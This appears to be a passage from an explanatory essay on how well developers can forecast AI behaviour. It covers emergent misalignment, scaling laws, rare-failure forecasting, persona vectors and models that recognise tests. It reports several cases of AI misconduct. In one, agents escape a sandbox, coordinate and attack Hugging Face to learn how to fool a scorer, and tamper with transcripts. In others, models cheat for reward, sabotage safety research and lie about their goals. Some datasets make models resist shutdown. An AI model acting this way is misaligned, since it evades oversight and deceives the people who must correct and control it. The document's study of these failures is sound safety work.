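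Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of too much training. The models learned most of the coding task before their other answers changed. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped training before the change and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. With GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they could not inspect, making each adjustment to the weights smaller removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

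It helps developers that the effect can be avoided, but this does not mean they could have foreseen it. To find the right moment to stop training, the researchers had to test successive versions of the model for misalignment on subjects unrelated to code. A developer who had never heard of the effect would have had no reason to run these tests.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, and it became broadly misaligned. They then trained it on sound financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Few designers would have thought to consider answer length when predicting whether bad advice would make a model malicious.

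Some other remedies only partly solve the problem. Developers can mix the bad examples with many good ones, train the model on good examples afterwards, or include an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Evans reports that models trained in these ways look almost normal on basic questions but still give malicious answers in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, which no developer would choose for a product. Evans describes an Anthropic follow-up closer to normal practice, in which researchers trained a Claude model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it developed other bad behaviours unrelated to programming. When the researchers used it on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it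 sometimes reasoned privately that its real goal was to maximise reward, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful.

Such reasoning is some evidence that a system can come to pursue reward, at least if it was trained on a lot of text about reward. However, a model's account of its own goals may be no more reliable than a person's. Evans also describes an accidental case at Anthropic, which had trained some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure their abilities. The company later discovered that these models had become somewhat malicious themselves.

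### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger failure occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access, but could install software through an internal service. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and expected the agents to remain isolated from the internet and from one another.

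Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. One of the investigators wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

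In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had attacked to look for answers to the test, but in August Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Each task required an agent to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found another way to produce the codes, but they expected the scorer to reject codes obtained this way. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how to fool the scorer.

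This conclusion rests on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are the most direct evidence available. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, though they received more than a thousand transcripts. The agents had also tampered, on a small scale, with parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions online as a primary cause. The two explanations are compatible, since agents may have started by looking for answers and later turned to the scorer.

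The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the code, not how an agent had obtained it, so the attack did not improve their scores. This makes the incident harder to predict than CoastRunners, because someone who worked out which actions score best would have had reason to expect the agents to submit the code and stop. To foresee the attack, they would have had to know that the agents would read a published description of the test and draw a false conclusion from it.

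OpenAI had some warning, however. According to its timeline, an agent left a message for others on 12 May, during training, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. A team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew by July that agents could behave like this, but they had learned it by watching them.

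OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams. It also found that agents probed the limits of their surroundings more and more often during training, and that training then rewarded this. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the incident resembles emergent misalignment, because behaviour learned in one setting spread to another where nobody wanted it. However, OpenAI reached this explanation only after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask in such cases whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether it appeared suddenly.

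Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, but some called it unethical and refused. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, but went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". To predict what each agent would do, a designer who knew the model's weights and instructions would also have needed to know what that agent was about to read.

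### How much it helps to foresee the kind

One can reply that developers should not have been surprised, because they had known for decades what kind of behavior to expect, even if they failed to foresee particular cases. Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might carry out its instructions in ways its makers would regret, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident includes the CoastRunners boat as an earlier example of the same problem.

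The reply works well for the chess study. Palisade gave the models a goal they could hardly reach by fair play and a computer on which they could cheat, and Wiener would probably not have been surprised by the result. The reply also explains why the agents at OpenAI looked for ways around their tasks. It works much less well for emergent misalignment, because praising Nazis does not raise a model's score for writing code. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that several goals can fit the same training data does cover that case, but a designer could not use it to predict that insecure code will affect a model's views on politics while secure code will not.

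Knowing what kind of behaviour to expect is most useful for precautions that don't depend on the details. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Someone who expected agents to look for workarounds when a task was impossible could have removed these tasks, or given the agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI now says it is training its models to report broken tasks and stop.

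Monitoring also helps when designers know roughly what to look for. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It improved its monitors after the incident, so the estimate may be too favorable. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work but had not applied them to this test. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had left these out of the test to measure what the models could do without the usual safeguards.

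But a designer who knows what kind of failure to expect still can't tell how often it will occur. In the chess study, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of trials and its successor o1 in none, yet Wiener's warning applies equally to both. A kind as broad as "pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended" also covers almost any failure. A designer can't prepare for all of them, and has to decide which limits are worth relying on.

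OpenAI had prepared for agents that might go beyond their tasks, which is partly why it put them in sandboxes. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the internal service. A chess program can output only chess moves, but a sandbox is reliable only if the surrounding software has no flaw the agent can exploit. OpenAI was testing these agents on their ability to find such flaws.

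## How well developers can forecast a general-purpose model

Developers who cannot be sure of limiting what a model does can still try to predict its behavior from measurements, for example by testing small models and extrapolating to a large one. They can forecast some quantities very accurately this way, but those quantities tend to be averages.

### Forecasting the loss

Developers of language models are best at forecasting the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, they take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and the number of weights. A common version of the law for computation is

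*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the computation used in training and *L*₀ is a floor that more computation cannot lower. Developers estimate *L*₀, *a* and *b* from small models.

Suppose the floor is 1.5, a small model has a loss of 2.5, and *b* is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. With 10,000 times as much computation, that part falls from 1 to about 0.63, so the developer predicts a loss of about 2.13.

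According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code shortly after training began. Researchers made the prediction by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

But the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens. A fall from 2.5 to 2.13 means the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rises from about 8 to about 12 per cent. The developer can't tell from this which predictions improved, because the same fall could come from better grammar, better arithmetic or more memorised text.

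### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that specific abilities can jump while the loss falls smoothly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion weights got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

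Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test uses exact matching, so that a ten-token answer counts as right only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of a completely right answer rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily. They found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact matching. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit in arithmetic, the improvement was much smoother.

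This is a strong argument against the idea that something abrupt happens inside the network. It is less reassuring for a forecaster, because users care about whole answers, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A developer who has already measured the smooth curve can work out when a model will start getting whole answers right. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4, predicting its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the developer first has to choose which ability to forecast. OpenAI also reported that larger models had been doing worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

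### Trends in capability

Another approach is to forecast how long a task a model can complete. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that an agent's chance of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, *t*, which can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour one.

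METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though it later lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. Extrapolation is difficult because the growth rate depends on the period chosen. In the same figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Extending the longer trend for a year gives 3.6-fold growth, while extending the recent one gives 17-fold growth. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models have already reached.

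Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have expected about 8 points a year. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded from recent test results that the median expert in its surveys was also substantially underestimating progress.

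### Where a user can rely on a model

Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task needs a more specific forecast than any of these. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes predicting whether a system will give a valid result in each case, where validity, *V*, can mean correctness, safety or anything else users care about. Its definition of unpredictability, written out, is

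*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F*_b of E[*S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)]

where *i* is the input, *s* the system and *u* the user, *F*_b is the set of forecasting methods that fit within budget *b*, and *S* measures how far a forecast is from the actual result, *v*. A system that always fails has a *Q* of zero, so predictability alone is no recommendation.

The paper therefore also defines a valid operating range, the largest set of cases in which average validity is at least *ω* and average forecasting error is at most *σ*. Suppose a self-driving car completes 98 per cent of journeys in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, and a passenger wants 95 per cent success with a squared error of at most 0.05. The error is about 0.02 in clear weather and 0.24 in fog, so only clear weather qualifies.

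However, both conditions are averages, so the largest range that meets them includes some foggy journeys. If 7 per cent of the journeys are foggy, average success is still 95.3 per cent and the average error is about 0.035. A developer who wants passengers to be safe in fog has to apply the conditions to foggy journeys separately.

The approach has worked fairly well for tasks with right answers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reviews a case in which researchers trained a small program to predict whether GPT-3 models would succeed at formatting data. By rejecting every task that the program gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success, they avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 69 per cent. These figures imply that the models would have got about 4 per cent of the rejected tasks right,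 so the program's estimates for those tasks were too low.

Researchers rated tasks by how much they demand of 18 abilities, then used the ratings to predict which tasks 15 language models would get right. Given one task a model got right and one it got wrong, the method rated the first as likelier to succeed about 84 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of task. Ordinary people do much worse. In experiments where they forecast an AI's success, their average squared error was about 0.25, the same as always answering 50 per cent. They lost too much trust in the AI after it got a question they found easy wrong, and gained too much after it got a hard one right.

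### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Small tests can miss rare failures in a language model, just as they can in a music generator. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it will produce a given harmful behaviour, even if that behaviour didn't appear in the test. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities of its tokens, much as a music generator's builders can for a song. They then look at how *p*, the probability for the most dangerous query, grows with the number of queries, *n*. The value of −log *p* falls roughly as a power of *n*, so every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the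 same factor.

In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 queries. Between 100 and 1,000 queries, −log₁₀ *p* fell from 6 to 4, and the developer assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries will also multiply it by two-thirds.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* for the most dangerous query | Its chance of producing the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
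| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The researchers fit the trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

They also forecast the chance that the behaviour will occur at least once, which is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ) if users send each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has a chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one case is about 63 per cent.

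To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. If the forecast was 1 in 60, the true chance could easily be 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. Such a forecast is still useful to somebody who would otherwise have assumed the chance was close to zero.

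The errors can be large, though. Across all the settings in this experiment, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000.

The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a forecast for billions of queries would have to extrapolate further. They also assumed that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model adapt their queries to it. The method can forecast only a behaviour that somebody has already described well enough to recognise.

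### Predicting conduct from the training data

Jones and colleagues' method requires a trained model to test. Before fine-tuning, a developer can examine only the data and the original model. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses dataset statistics and short probes to predict how much fine-tuning will improve performance. Its developers warn against treating it as a safety filter, and predicting changes in conduct requires other methods.

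One is the persona vector, which researchers introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to avoid it, and the average difference in its internal activity gives a direction, *v*. To screen a dataset, they calculate

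Δ = average of [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)] · *v*

where *a* is the model's internal activity, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer in the training data and *y*′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose the training answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own answers average 2.8, training has little reason to make it more sycophantic, but if they average 1.0, the data will probably push it that way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this comparison can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

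The directions seem stable enough for this purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in pre-training and still change the same traits when researchers apply them to the finished model. But the method works only for traits chosen beforehand. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of training a model on the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two datasets on every fact, and the researchers could not tell whether it reflected the misalignment they were looking for. The paper adds that such a detector cannot flag a kind of failure that nobody anticipated.

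Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested prediction on a larger scale. They compiled more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, such as deception. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase one of the failures. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it did not, the best model ranked the two correctly 65 per cent of the time, and some did no better than chance.

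Chen and colleagues' own forecaster got 80 per cent of its forecasts right. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the examples push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs and how prone the model already is to it. They fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. Testing on stronger models makes the result more convincing, because training on insecure code had affected some large models much more than small ones.

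The improvement is modest. About 22 per cent of the test cases showed an increase, so always forecasting 22 per cent would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the new forecaster. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the resulting models did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in longer conversations.

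Some datasets contain very few clues to how training on them will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other subjects, and found 6,575 of them. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

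Ye and colleagues showed 64 of these datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked them which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. In 63 per cent of their answers, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most of the datasets cause several of the eight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent, but some of the correct answers were easy to get. Two-thirds of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. If the only correct answer is the behaviour each dataset was built to cause, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent, while guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent.

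In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance at predicting whether a failure would increase at all. Ye and colleagues told the model that every dataset had a side effect and asked it to predict what the effect was. Developers usually face the harder question of whether a dataset has a side effect at all, because nobody tells them that it does.

These datasets are probably harder to judge than most, because the search favoured surprising ones. They contain only about 150 examples each, their effects are often small, and some effects disappear when the researchers repeat the training. Still, 72 per cent of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried, so the effects depend largely on the data. This gives some hope of predicting the effects from the data, though only 53 per cent of the most surprising datasets had the same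 effect in every model.

### Models that recognise a test

These forecasts all assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found reason to doubt this. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deceiving its users, and its rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be being evaluated, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to situations a model believes are real.

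A model's ability to recognise tests can distort a forecast considerably. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent. A larger test of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error, and extrapolating from it with Jones and colleagues' method would carry the error forward.

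Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by using queries that people sent to earlier models. Jones and colleagues suggest such queries for a different reason, which is that test queries should resemble those in real use. Such queries are less helpful for a new product or for agents doing work that nobody has given them before. Chen and colleagues also warn that developers who repeatedly retrain a model after it fails a test may fit it to that test, or even teach it to hide the problem.

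### What developers can claim before release

Developers publish the results of their tests in documents called system cards. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer can reasonably make such a claim before release because it covers specific abilities that people have already tested in the finished model, not everything the model will do.

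A developer has much weaker grounds for claiming that a model's training had no unwanted effects. Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, partly on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and discovered only after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. Unlike the insecure code, this was ordinary training data for a commercial product. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

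When tests leave a danger uncertain, a developer can act as if it were real. OpenAI took this precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, by treating it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. OpenAI could do so without predicting any particular attack, but only because it had already listed cybersecurity as a danger.
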